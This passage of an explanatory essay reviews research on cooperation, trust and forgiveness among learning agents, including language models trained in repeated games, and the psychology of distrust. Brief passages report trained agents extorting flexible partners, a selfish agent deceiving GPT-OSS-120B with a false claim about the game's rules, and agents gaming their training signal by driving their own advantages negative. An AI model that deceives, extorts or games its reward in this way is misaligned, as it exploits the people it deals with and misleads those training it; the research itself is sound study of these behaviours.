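The slide into defection isn't always smooth. If both learners stop defecting in the same round, they earn 3 each and may keep cooperating for a while. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier theory on learners without memory, which found that they never value cooperation above defection at equilibrium. In some settings, there is an equilibrium where they value both moves equally and partially cooperate, but Bertrand and colleagues regard it as an artefact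 of having no memory.

### What memory and noise change

A learner that remembers one round has four situations to tell apart and eight estimates to keep, which is enough for it to reward and punish its partner. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studied pairs of such learners, using a close relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates from the average value of the learner's likely next moves instead of the value of the best one. When exploration is rare, only three strategies are stable when both learners use them: always defect, Pavlov, and a version of grim trigger that cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated.

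Tit-for-tat is missing from that list. Suppose a learner and its partner both play tit-for-tat, and the partner has just defected once. If the learner retaliates, the two take turns defecting and the learner averages 2.5 a round. If it cooperates instead, mutual cooperation resumes and it gets 3 a round. A learner with γ above two thirds therefore learns to cooperate after the defection, which departs from tit-for-tat.

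The always-defect strategy is stable whatever the settings, but Pavlov is stable only if learners give enough weight to future rewards. Defecting against a Pavlov partner gains T − R at once and loses R − P in the next round, when both players defect before they resume cooperating. So when exploration is negligible, the discount factor γ must exceed (T − R)/(R − P). With the tournament payoffs, both differences are 2, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Grim trigger needs only γ above one half, but a single exploratory defection can end its cooperation.

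The encouraging results therefore come from games with a smaller temptation. On a scale where mutual cooperation scores 3 and mutual defection scores 1, Barfuss and Meylahn's two games set the temptation at 4 and 3.5. They first removed all chance from learning by giving each learner perfect information about its partner's current strategy. Starting from 250 random sets of estimates, at most 40–50% of pairs reached Pavlov, and only with a small step size and little exploration. When learners had to estimate values from batches of a few thousand rounds, the share rose above 80%. Barfuss and Meylahn suspect that noise in these estimates moves pairs out of always-defect and grim trigger more easily than out of Pavlov.

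The learners took on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach cooperation with batches, and a million without. The researchers suggest that a well-known 1996 experiment by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation between learners partly because it stopped too soon. At a hundred sales a day, a shop agent would need almost three years to play 100,000 rounds, all of them with the same customer.

### Optimistic starting values

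Bertrand and colleagues found a more direct route out of mutual defection, which depends on the estimates a learner starts with. Take payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and γ = 0.6, so that permanent mutual defection is worth 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5. Two learners start out defecting in every situation, with these estimates:

| After a round of | Defecting | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | 5 | 3 |
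| Mutual cooperation | 7 | 6 |

Both players defect, and the 5 falls towards 2.5. Once it drops below 3, both cooperate. They then defect again, because 7 is still more than 6, and for a time they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Each defection after mutual cooperation earns a reward of only 1, so the 7 falls too. When it drops below 6, the players have become Pavlov players. They keep cooperating, and the 6 rises towards 7.5, the value of cooperating forever.

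The starting estimate of 3 counts as optimistic because it exceeds 2.5. If it had been 2, the estimate for defecting would never have fallen below 2, and the pair would have defected forever. Bertrand and colleagues also require the 3 to be less than about 4.4 and the 6 to be between 4.4 and 7.5.

Bertrand and colleagues' proof assumes that both players share one table of estimates. Without exploration, the players always make the same move, so neither can exploit the other, which removes the main cause of the slide into defection. With exploration, their moves can differ. The proof shows that they will then, with high probability, play Pavlov or the alternating pattern that precedes it, if exploration and step size are small enough. In simulations with an exploration rate of ε = 0.2, no run reached cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues name the shared table as the main limitation, but note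 that Barfuss and Meylahn's separate learners also ended up playing Pavlov most of the time.

Optimism can also run out if a partner always defects, because the learner's estimate for cooperating would eventually fall below its estimate for defecting. If that partner then started cooperating, the learner could find out only through random exploration.

### Learners that count the partner's payoff

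Another approach changes what the learner tries to maximise. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, studied learners that try a slightly altered version of their whole strategy and keep the change if it does better by some standard. For a selfish learner, the standard is its own payoff against the partner's current strategy. In 100,000 runs of a game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the partner 2, pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation about 6% of the time, and most ended in mutual defection.

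The alternative is "fairness-mediated team learning". When the two players' payoffs are close, a learner using this method mostly accepts changes that raise their combined payoff. As the gap widens, it increasingly accepts only changes that narrow the gap. Pairing one such learner with a selfish one was enough to produce cooperation in most runs, even when both began by always defecting.

Two defectors have equal payoffs, so the fair learner first tries to raise their combined payoff. It starts to cooperate occasionally, even though this lowers its own payoff. Because it also cares about the gap between the two payoffs, it doesn't cooperate unconditionally. Through many small changes, it can reach a strategy under which its partner earns the most by cooperating, and the partner, still entirely selfish, learns to do so. Both concerns are necessary. A learner that valued only the combined payoff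 tended to cooperate unconditionally while its partner defected, and one that valued only fairness reached payoffs that were equal but low.

When McAvoy and colleagues let successful learning rules spread through a population, the fair rule needed time to win. Selfish learning won if players judged the rules after fewer than about 20 learning steps, and the fair rule won outright after about 60. The fair rule also requires a learner to know its partner's payoff. An assistant rarely knows the user's payoff, and a user who lies about what they need is misreporting it.

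People also seem to care about the gap between their own earnings and their partner's. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants unknowingly played against a generous or an extortionate computer program. Participants earned the most money against either program by cooperating in every round, but the extortionate program then received a much larger share. Participants cooperated in about 31% of the first three rounds. By the last three, the rate was 85% against the generous program and 33% against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when participants knew they were playing a computer.

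Selfish learners can also escape defection by changing partners. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (*Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, 2021) simulated 1,000 learners with the tournament payoffs. In fixed pairs, average payoffs ended slightly above 1. When each learner drew a new partner after every learning step, the average fell at first and then rose to 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation.

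At the start, most partners tolerate exploitation, so learners drift towards defection. But a few of the initial strategies reciprocate, returning cooperation and punishing defection, and some of these survive as cooperation declines. Once defectors are the majority, meeting a reciprocator makes a defector slightly more likely to cooperate, because cooperating with reciprocators earns more reward than defecting against them. The reciprocators in turn become somewhat more forgiving, but not enough to make defection the better choice. In fixed pairs, by contrast, a reciprocator can influence only one partner.

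These encounters last few learning steps, but each is a repeated game averaging 10,000 rounds, so a reciprocator has many chances to make defection less rewarding. A customer who buys one drink has no later round in which to retaliate. The population also needs a few reciprocators at the start, because changing partners doesn't help if everyone begins by always defecting.

### Language models trained on their own rewards

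Language models start with habits learned from human text, which might have protected them from the slide. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested this with models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three games of ten rounds each:

- The repeated prisoner's dilemma had the tournament payoffs, with the moves labelled A and B so that models would be less likely to recognise the game.
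- In a bargaining game without messages, two players divided hats, books and balls. Each player valued each type of item at 1 or 10 and could see the other's values.
- In Trust-and-Split, each player privately received rock, paper or scissors. The winning hand made a coin worth 10 to its holder and the losing hand made it worth 1. The players exchanged one message each and then both claimed some of the ten coins.

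In both bargaining games, if the players' claims add up to more than the supply, they are reduced in proportion. Two players who each claim all ten coins therefore get five each, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 a round on average. If they always left the coins to the player who valued them more, they would average 50.

The ordinary training method calculates the difference between each game's outcome and the average of similar games, called the advantage. It then makes moves more likely if they led to above-average results. Each agent learned only from its own reward and played against a copy of the same model. In every game and every model family, training ended in greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, agents told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed every coin.

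Piche and colleagues trained a second set of agents on the sum of both players' rewards. These agents did much better together but had no defence against greedy ones. In Trust-and-Split, two of them averaged 49.9 each, but when one played a greedy agent, it got 17.5 and the greedy agent got 50.6. Compared with what each of two cooperators earns, the greedy agent gained less than a point and the cooperator lost more than 32. Selfish training still produced greed because it did not count the partner's loss.

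### How advantage alignment changes the signal

Piche and colleagues then adapted advantage alignment, a method that Duque and colleagues had introduced for small neural networks in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Training normally reinforces agent 1's move in round t according to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage alignment adds a second term:

credit(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

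The sum runs over all earlier rounds k and measures how well the game has recently gone for agent 1. A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage, and β sets the weight of the new term. Training reinforces moves that benefit the other agent if the game has gone well for agent 1, and discourages them if it has gone badly, because the sum is then negative.

Suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and +3 for its partner. The settings used for the prisoner's dilemma are β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. With these, a past sum of +2 gives a credit of −1 + 0.45 × 3 × 2 = 1.7, so cooperation becomes more likely. A past sum of −2 gives a credit of −3.7, so cooperation becomes less likely. Ordinary training would use the −1 in both cases.

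Only training needs the partner's rewards. Once trained, the agent is a normal language model that reads the history of the game and replies. The original paper also proves that advantage alignment preserves Nash equilibria, the outcomes where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is one of them, so the method can make training less likely to end there but can't remove that equilibrium.

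In the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting agents cooperated with each other and with a partner who always cooperates. Against one who always defects, they lost the first round and then defected, which works out at 0.9 a round. The average payoffs per round in the bargaining games were as follows, with the first-named player's payoff first:

| Pairing | Bargaining without messages | Trust-and-Split |
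|---|---|---|
| Aligned agent and its copy | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Aligned agent and cooperator | 134.0 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Aligned agent and defector | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Cooperator and defector | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |
| Two defectors | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |

The aligned agents are hard to exploit. In Trust-and-Split, a cooperator earns 37.1 against them and a defector only 30.0. However, the cooperator would have earned 49.9 with another cooperator. Like the aspiration learners in Masuda and Nakamura's simulations, the aligned agents take advantage of partners who don't retaliate, though much less severely.

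The averages also hide some failures. In each bargaining game, two of the eight training runs ended at the payoff for persistent defection. If those two runs scored 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. All eight runs used the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. When Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on Olmo 3, another model of that size, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

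The added term accounts for much of the improvement, because every run became greedy with β = 0. But a large β creates a different problem, as Piche and colleagues found that agents could raise the added term by making their own advantages negative, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

### Working out who the partner is

Advantage alignment builds the partner's interests into training. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (2026) found that, at least in small networks, training with varied partners can produce cooperation without this. They trained agents to maximise only their own reward in 100-round prisoner's dilemmas. Half the games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple fixed strategies with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents had to work out which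 kind of partner they had from its moves.

These agents learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or identified the partner at the start of each game, the agents collapsed into mutual defection. It seems odd that knowing less about a partner should help, but Weis and colleagues traced the reason in separate experiments:

1. An agent trained only against random fixed strategies learns to identify its partner during the game and switch to whatever earns most against it. It does this from the history of play, with no change to its weights, which is known as in-context learning.
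2. That flexibility makes it open to extortion. A new agent trained against it learns to play so that the flexible agent's best reply is to cooperate, while the new agent keeps the larger share.
3. When two extortioners meet, each pushes the other towards cooperating. Further training strengthens this until both mostly cooperate.

An agent that knows from the start whom it faces has no need to adapt during the game, so its partner can't influence how it adapts. The resulting cooperation does not come from goodwill. When these agents identified a partner whose fixed strategy didn't resemble tit-for-tat, they defected heavily, and a partner who always cooperates would be an obvious target.

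Weis and colleagues argue that their approach should extend to large models, which already learn in context and train on varied material. But their own agents were small recurrent networks, and with one of their two training methods, some pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation and later fell back into mutual defection.

### Which partners, and what happens when they reform

Piche and colleagues tested their agents against fixed cooperators and defectors, greedy and cooperative trained models, and copies of the same agents. In a tougher test, they trained a new selfish agent to beat a frozen opponent. Against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, set to low reasoning effort, the new agent began to win after about 50 training steps in Trust-and-Split. Among other tricks, it claimed that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. Similar methods beat GPT-5 nano in a single run. Against frozen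 aligned agents, the new agent found nothing to exploit and learned to cooperate.

None of these opponents was human. A selfish agent that learns by trial and error over hundreds of training steps searches for weaknesses, but only within the game's rules and with one message a round. The journalists who bankrupted Claudius used forged documents and an invented company policy. Trust-and-Split also shows both hands at the end of every round, so an agent can see which claims were greedy and punish them. The same agent may have no defence in a shop, where it might never discover a lie.

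The only evidence on partners who reform comes from three published example games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the aligned agent defected in round 3 after its partner had defected, then cooperated in rounds 4 and 5. In the bargaining game without messages, the agent retaliated in rounds 3 and 4 for a defection in round 2, then cooperated. In Trust-and-Split, the agent retaliated in round 7 and cooperated again in round 9. These games show that the agents can forgive, but Piche and colleagues don't report how often they do, or how they respond after a long run of defections. In the Trust-and-Split game, the partner resumed cooperating before the agent did, so two aligned agents that were defecting against each other might both wait for the other to start.

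A longer history could make recovery harder. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of language models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Across six games with two possible moves, the post-trained models cooperated less on average in every case when shown more past rounds. In six of the seven families, the drop was larger than in the raw model. Most of the extra drop had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, so it doesn't require training against selfish opponents.

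The aligned agents' weights don't change after training, so a defector in one game can't make them harsher towards the next partner unless they keep a record of that game. An agent that kept learning from its own rewards after release would lack this protection. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) describes another design, in which Lerer and Peysakhovich trained cooperative and defecting behaviour separately and switched between them according to how the game was going. The developer of such a system could set the condition for resuming cooperation directly instead of relying on training to instil it.

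## Why distrust outlasts its cause and spreads to strangers

Aspiration learners and Q-learners can both miss a partner's reform once they have almost stopped cooperating. The same can happen to any learner whose opinion of a partner affects how often it deals with them. Such a learner keeps dealing with a partner it thinks too well of and so discovers its mistake, but the opposite mistake persists because the learner stays away.

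Researchers call this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's story of a cat that sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, hot or cold. The same thing happens with online reviews. Shoppers avoid a product with poor early reviews, so it gets few new reviews that could correct them.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a learner can come to underrate a group even if it only reduces contact after bad experiences, without ending it. For example, a firm that has had bad luck with a few graduates of one university and now hires fewer of them will tend to underrate that university, even if it judges each graduate fairly.

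### Ten more samples or one

In Denrell's example, a learner draws two payoffs from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It draws ten more if their average is positive but only one more if their average is negative, and then averages all its draws. Across many such learners, the mean of these final averages is −0.141, and 58.7% are negative.

The learner weighs every payoff equally, so its error comes entirely from when it stops sampling. The first two draws make up 2 of its 12 observations after a good start, but 2 of only 3 after a bad one. Later draws average 0, so a first impression of +1 shrinks to about 0.17, while one of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. First impressions are on average 0.564 away from zero, so good starts end at a mean of 0.094 and bad starts at −0.376, with a midpoint of −0.141.

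Denrell's general formula is:

mean error = −σ√k(h − l)e^(−c²k/2σ²) / [√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs and k is the number of first draws. The learner draws h more payoffs if its first average is above a cut-off c, and l more otherwise. When h and l are equal, the error is zero. When l is larger, the error is positive, so an inspector who makes more checks on people who start badly will end up slightly too generous. More erratic payoffs increase the size of the error, which is −0.705 at σ = 5. Complete avoidance after a bad start (l = 0) would change the baseline error from −0.141 to −0.235.

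The share of learners with negative averages doesn't depend on σ, because changing σ rescales the averages without changing their signs. Denrell gives 58.7% for σ = 1 and 58.3% for σ = 5, but the exact figure is 58.5% for both. About 37% of learners with a good start end up with a negative average, while only about 20% of those with a bad start end up with a positive one.

### What holds in general

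Denrell proves that the result holds beyond the bell curve and these sample sizes. For any distribution of payoffs, learners that take a larger second sample after a better first average will underestimate the payoff on average, and learners that do the opposite will overestimate it. If the distribution is symmetric with a single peak, most learners err in the same direction as the average. The average error also appears in learners that start from an accurate estimate and give recent payoffs more weight, as a Q-learner does.

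Bayesian learners revise a prior belief by as much as the evidence warrants, so they allow for the fact that a small sample proves little. Denrell shows that their mean belief after sampling equals the mean of the prior, but that more than half of them end up with a belief below that mean if the prior and the payoffs both follow bell curves. Under the policy of drawing ten more or one more, 53.4% ended up below it when the payoff variance was 1, and 57.7% when it was 5.

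Both results can be true because the pessimists hold milder views than the optimists. The pessimists have seen less, so their beliefs stay closer to the prior. If 57 learners in 100 hold a belief of −0.3 and the other 43 hold a belief of +0.4, most are pessimists, but the average belief is about zero.

A Bayesian learner with a low estimate of someone keeps track of the fact that it rests on only three observations. A learner that stores only an average will treat an estimate based on three dealings as if it came from three hundred. In both cases, the error fades only if the learner keeps getting new samples, and it gets none from someone it has stopped dealing with.

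### Learning only about the people one trusts

People and agents often get only selective feedback about others, learning whether someone was trustworthy only when they trusted them. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it turned away would have repaid, and an assistant that refuses a request seldom learns whether the person asking was honest.

Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning tested the effect of this in *Why So Cynical?* (2010). According to PsyBlog's *The Trust Gap*, 120 participants watched 56 short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one with €7.50. If they did, the money became €30, which the stranger could share equally or keep. Some participants learned what every stranger had chosen, some learned it only for the strangers they had trusted, and some learned nothing.

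Participants expected 52% of the strangers to share, but 80% did. By their estimate, trusting was worth €7.80 on average, barely more than the €7.50 they already had. It was actually worth €12. Participants with full feedback raised their estimate to 71% and trusted 70.1% of the time. *Trust as a personal resource*, a later account by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, reports that people in the other two groups failed to notice that their scepticism was unwarranted. It also says the bias vanished with full feedback, but 71% is still nine points too low, and the original abstract claims only that cynicism fell.

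The experiment shows that selective feedback can preserve a low opinion, but not that it creates one. Participants were pessimistic before they saw any videos, and those who got no feedback stayed pessimistic too.

The people with selective feedback also learned surprisingly little. Someone who trusted half of the strangers would have seen 28 outcomes, about 80% of them good if they chose no better than chance. Averaging those outcomes would have corrected the estimate. Perhaps participants credited the good outcomes to their own skill in choosing and kept their low opinion of everyone else. If 80% of the people they trusted shared, and they assumed that only 24% of the others would have, their overall estimate would stay at 52%.

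Fetchenhauer and colleagues report that people commonly underestimate how trustworthy others are. Across many studies, about 75% of people proved trustworthy, and participants' estimates were 20% to 30% too low. Senior managers of an international bank also guessed too low in all 51 sessions the researchers ran with them. However, the trustee in these games can only split the money evenly or keep it all. Low expectations were closer to the truth in the original trust game, where trustors lost money on average.

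People also trust more often than their beliefs would justify, which gives them some protection against lasting distrust. *Trust versus Rationality* (Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer) describes two studies in which participants put the chance that a partner would return their money at 45% and 59%. The true rates were 79% and 90%. Offered a lottery with the same stakes, participants wanted at least a 62% or 75% chance of winning before they would play. By that standard only 30% should have trusted their partner, but 64% and 56% did. The paper attributes this to a social norm against insulting strangers by implying that they are dishonest. Politeness therefore gives people evidence about strangers that they would miss if they acted only on their expectations.

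### When distrust changes the other person

Distrust can affect people's choices in repeated dealings, but the strangers in the videos had already made theirs. Psychologie Aktuell's *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, a conference abstract, describes a follow-up with repeated trust games. Fetchenhauer and his co-workers expected both trust and trustworthiness to rise if players learned how their partners behaved and to decline steadily if they didn't. The abstract gives no results.

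A study by Stavrova and others, cited by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, offers some evidence of such a loop outside the laboratory. It followed nearly 20,000 Americans for four years. Cynical people later reported more disrespectful treatment, and people who reported disrespect later became more cynical. If the cynics' manner provoked the disrespect, they were right about how people treated them but wrong about how people would have treated someone friendlier. They would have to behave differently to find this out, because more feedback of the same kind wouldn't reveal it.

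### How suspicion carries over to the next person

Bayes' rule shows how an agent's general expectation about people affects its reading of a particular person. For example, a customer's report that a parcel never arrived is ambiguous. If 60% of customers acting in bad faith report this, compared with 10% of honest customers, a customer acting in bad faith is six times as likely to make the report as an honest one.

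A trusting agent expects 5% of customers to be in bad faith, which is odds of 1 to 19. When a customer reports a missing parcel, the agent multiplies those odds by six, giving 6 to 19, or 24%. A wary agent that expects 50% applies the same rule to the same report, and its odds rise from even to 6 to 1, or 86%. If the true rate is 5%, about three quarters of the customers who report a missing parcel are honest, but the wary agent thinks each of them is probably cheating.

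Later good behaviour can reduce an agent's suspicion. About 40% of bad-faith customers and 90% of honest ones would complete a dealing without such a report, so each such dealing multiplies the odds of bad faith by four ninths. Two of them lower the trusting agent's suspicion from 24% to 6%. The wary agent needs six to get below 5%, and it won't see any if it refuses to serve people it thinks are probably cheating.

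A prior can come from an agent's own dealings, from other people's accounts or, in a language model, from training text. A single betrayal can also produce a prior of 50% if the agent has little other evidence. The table shows an agent that expects 5% of people to act in bad faith and then has one bad experience. Each row treats the 5% as equivalent to evidence from a different number of earlier people.

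| Evidence behind the 5% | Expectation about the next stranger after one ambiguous act | After one proven betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 5.2% | 5.9% |
| 10 people | 6.7% | 13.6% |
| 1 person | 14.5% | 52.5% |

To get these figures, the agent adds the probability that this partner acted in bad faith to the number of bad-faith people already on its record, then divides by the total number of people, including this partner. With 100 people on record, an ambiguous act gives (5 + 0.24)/101, or 5.2%. The agent in the bottom right cell has in effect become the wary agent, and it will be 87% sure of bad faith when the next stranger reports a missing parcel.

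An agent can avoid spreading distrust to strangers by estimating the chance of bad faith separately for each partner and for people in general. Proof that a partner betrayed it should raise its estimate for that partner to nearly 100%, but should raise the general estimate only as much as one more person's behavior warrants.

As at the insurer's fraud desk, the agent's own suspicions shouldn't count as proof. Customers report a missing parcel 12.5% of the time. If the agent records every such report as fraud, its estimate of how often people in general commit fraud will settle at that rate, however many cases it records.

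An agent can correct a mistaken prior without finding out who lied. If half of customers were acting in bad faith, 35% of all customers would report missing parcels. A wary agent that sees reports from only 12.5% has good reason to lower its prior, provided it also counts the customers who report nothing.

It's less clear which group a betrayal should count against. After a bad experience with one driver, a passenger could become warier of that company's drivers, of all drivers or of people generally. Blaming a narrower group spares more strangers, but the passenger has less experience with that group, so each betrayal changes their estimate of it more. Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, describe how false beliefs about groups can form without a betrayal. If an early encounter with one group is rewarding enough,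 people may never try others that are just as good, and so come to believe in differences that don't exist.

### What one betrayal does to trust in the next person

*For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, from the McCombs School of Business, summarises 21 studies in which Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen measured this carry-over in nearly 12,000 people. Ten were online games in which participants exchanged money with one partner and later decided whether to trust a different one. In the other eleven, participants read about a situation such as lending something to a neighbour or asking a co-worker to keep a secret. They learned whether the person had honoured their trust, then rated how likely they were to trust someone else in a similar situation.

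A single experience changed how much people trusted the next person, and a bad experience had about twice the effect of a good one. The effect was especially strong when participants had trusted someone who then exploited them. It didn't occur when the partner was an algorithm, even one that kept all the money.

The twofold difference isn't necessarily a bias, because under simple counting a surprising result should move an estimate further than an expected one. Someone who expects two thirds of people to be trustworthy should react exactly twice as strongly to a betrayal as to a kept promise, while someone who expects half should react equally to both. Participants in the trust games described earlier expected roughly half, so if Roberts's participants were similar, they probably did overreact.

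Roberts gives two reasons why distrust spreads to strangers. People see a partner as a member of a group, so one driver's conduct changes what they expect of other drivers. They also want to avoid feeling exploited again. The change in expectations can be reasonable, but the bad feeling adds no information about the next driver, and it can keep a passenger from ever meeting one who would change their mind.

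An experiment by Schwerter and Zimmermann also suggests that trust doesn't depend on rational learning alone. Participants who had had good social experiences were substantially more willing to trust afterwards than those who had had bad ones. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the social side of the experience. Rational learning, changes in income and several kinds of mood effect couldn't explain the results, and the researchers point instead to irregularities in how people form beliefs.

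### Bad impressions can be easier to revise

Opinions of the person who behaved badly may be more flexible. In *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* (Siegel, Mathys and colleagues, 2018), participants predicted the choices of two agents who repeatedly decided whether to give someone painful electric shocks for money. The bad agent required £0.43 per extra shock and the good agent £2.40. Participants saw the agent's actual choice after each prediction.

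Participants were less certain about the bad agent's character than the good agent's, even though the researchers had matched the two sequences so that an ideal Bayesian observer would learn equally well about both. Their opinion of the bad agent also shifted more with each new choice, because a Bayesian learner makes larger revisions when it is less certain. They were still cautious with the bad agent, giving it an average of 3.36 in a later trust game, compared with 7.15 for the good agent.

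Siegel and colleagues found the same asymmetry across six studies. It didn't appear when participants judged skilled and unskilled basketball players, so it isn't a general response to poor performance. But when participants judged both the morals and the basketball skill of the same two agents, they were also less certain about the morally bad agent's skill.

In the last study, 364 participants watched an agent whose behaviour changed partway through. When the behaviour improved, people revised their opinion of a bad agent more than their opinion of a good one. Siegel and colleagues conclude that volatile beliefs can make forgiveness easier. The good agent's high rating had less room to rise, which may explain part of the difference. Participants also changed their ratings by an average of 22 points when behaviour worsened but only 11 when it improved by the same amount.

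Flexible beliefs help only if new evidence arrives. Siegel's participants saw every choice the agent made, whatever they thought of it, as did the people with full feedback in Fetchenhauer and Dunning's experiment. Outside the laboratory, someone who gives up on a bad partner stops seeing that partner's choices, and so misses any evidence that might have changed their mind. Siegel and colleagues caution that inflicting shocks for money is a fairly mild wrong, and that their results may not extend to serious wrongs such as assault.

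*Trust and Learning* (Bellucci and Dreher, 2021) reviews an experiment in which participants distrusted all untrustworthy partners to a similar extent, however untrustworthy each one was. In another, people were less willing to trust a partner who rarely reciprocated than to play a slot machine that paid out just as rarely. Bellucci and Dreher suggest that people attribute a partner's behavior to a stable personality. If so, a partner who improves from terrible to merely unreliable may be trusted no more than before.

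The flexibility also differs between people. *A Computational Phenotype of Disrupted Moral Inference in Borderline Personality Disorder* compared 20 untreated people with the disorder to 106 people without it. Participants overall were again less certain about the bad agent than the good one, but the gap was much smaller among those with the disorder.

### When caution is sensible

Distrust might be worth its errors if betrayal does enough harm. According to the "better safe than sorry" argument, people underestimate how trustworthy others are because misplaced trust does more harm than a missed opportunity. Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2018) similarly suggest that people with lower cognitive ability may adopt cynicism as a default that protects them from cunning people. In their data, more competent people were cynical only in societies that gave them reason to be.

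The argument is sound about how an agent should act. If trusting an honest person brings a gain of G and trusting a dishonest one brings a loss of L, trust is worthwhile on average when the chance of honesty exceeds L/(L + G). When the gain and loss are equal, that threshold is 50%. When the loss is ten times the gain, it is about 91%, so an agent that correctly expects 90% of people to be honest should still decline or ask for proof.

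People may set their thresholds higher still when another person is involved. *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) discusses evidence that people wanted a 54% chance of a good outcome before relying on a person, but only 37% before entering a lottery with the same payoffs. Later experiments have only partly replicated this. Someone who dislikes betrayal more than bad luck can set a higher threshold for relying on people even when their beliefs are accurate.

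None of this requires a false belief, and a false belief does harm when the stakes are low. Suppose the agent avoids the risky deal by lowering its estimate of honesty from 90% to 40%. It will then read ambiguous acts more harshly and turn down even deals where the gain and the loss are both 1, each worth 0.8 on average. A higher threshold for risky deals would have given the same protection without either problem.

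Caution reduces the evidence an agent receives, so even an accurate belief can go out of date. Trusting people to gather more evidence is worthwhile only if enough dealings lie ahead. Suppose an agent gains 1 when the person it trusts is honest and loses 1 otherwise. It puts the chance of honesty at 40%, but sees a one-in-ten chance that the true figure is 80%. It expects to lose 0.2 each time it trusts someone, or 2 over ten trials. If the true figure is 80%, it can expect to gain 0.6 from every later dealing. Assuming ten trials are enough to tell, the expected gain outweighs the loss once the agent expects more than about 33 further dealings. With fewer, the agent does better to keep refusing, even though it may be wrong about people.

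## Rules that forgive without inviting exploitation

An agent with outdated beliefs about a partner can still treat that partner well if it follows a suitable rule. The rule must limit what a defector can gain and leave a way back to cooperation.

Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, require that whenever a partner's defections push the agent's average payoff below R, the payoff for mutual cooperation, the partner's average also falls below R. Cooperation must also recover, both after an error and after a defector starts cooperating. Their formal test of recovery covers only errors, and requires two copies of the rule to cooperate almost all the time when errors are rare enough.

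The two demands conflict because a mistaken defection looks the same as a malicious one. The agent has to forgive the mistake and punish the malice without knowing which it faces. Three of the classic rules fail at least one of the demands:

- Tit-for-tat recovers badly from errors. The alternating defections that follow one mistake last until another error, which is as likely to bring mutual defection as mutual cooperation. In the long run, two copies spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four outcomes and average 2.25, however rare the errors are. It does respond to a change of heart, because it returns a defector's first cooperative move in the next round.
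- Grim trigger never recovers from anything.
- Pavlov recovers from errors but doesn't deter a steady defector, who earns 5 and 1 in turn and so averages 3, exactly what cooperating would pay. It can also mishandle a reform. If the defector starts cooperating in a round when Pavlov defects, Pavlov gets 5 and keeps defecting.

### How much forgiveness is safe

Generous tit-for-tat always cooperates after its partner cooperates. After its partner defects, it cooperates with probability q, its forgiveness rate. A higher q ends feuds sooner but makes defection more tempting.

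Take first a partner who defects once and then returns to cooperating. The defection gains T − R. In the next round the agent retaliates with probability 1 − q, which costs the partner R − S. The defection doesn't pay if

T − R ≤ (1 − q)(R − S), or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S).

A partner who always defects gets T when the agent forgives and P when it doesn't. That pays no better than cooperating if

qT + (1 − q)P ≤ R, or q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

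The forgiveness rate must satisfy both conditions, so the smaller bound applies. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the bounds are 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and 2/4 = 1/2, so the limit is one third. At exactly one third, an occasional defector breaks even, so Murase and Baek require a rate strictly below the bound.

At this rate a steady defector earns 5/3 + 2/3, or about 2.33 a round, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The forgiving agent earns about 0.67, whereas it would earn 1 by defecting throughout, so it gives up a third of a point per round, indefinitely, to keep the offer of cooperation open. In return, when two forgiving agents play each other, retaliation ends quickly. After one mistaken defection, there is a one-in-three chance of no retaliation, and on average two retaliations follow before cooperation resumes.

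Masuda and Nakamura consider generous tit-for-tat too generous to both steady defectors and unconditional cooperators. Being too generous to unconditional cooperators means only that it doesn't exploit people who never retaliate, which is not a fault in an agent meant to serve them.

A more practical weakness is that the safe rate of forgiveness depends on the payoffs. If the temptation payoff is 5.5 but the agent believes it is 5, the agent will forgive twice as often as it safely can, because the higher payoff lowers the bound from one third to one sixth.

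### Accepting punishment for one's own errors

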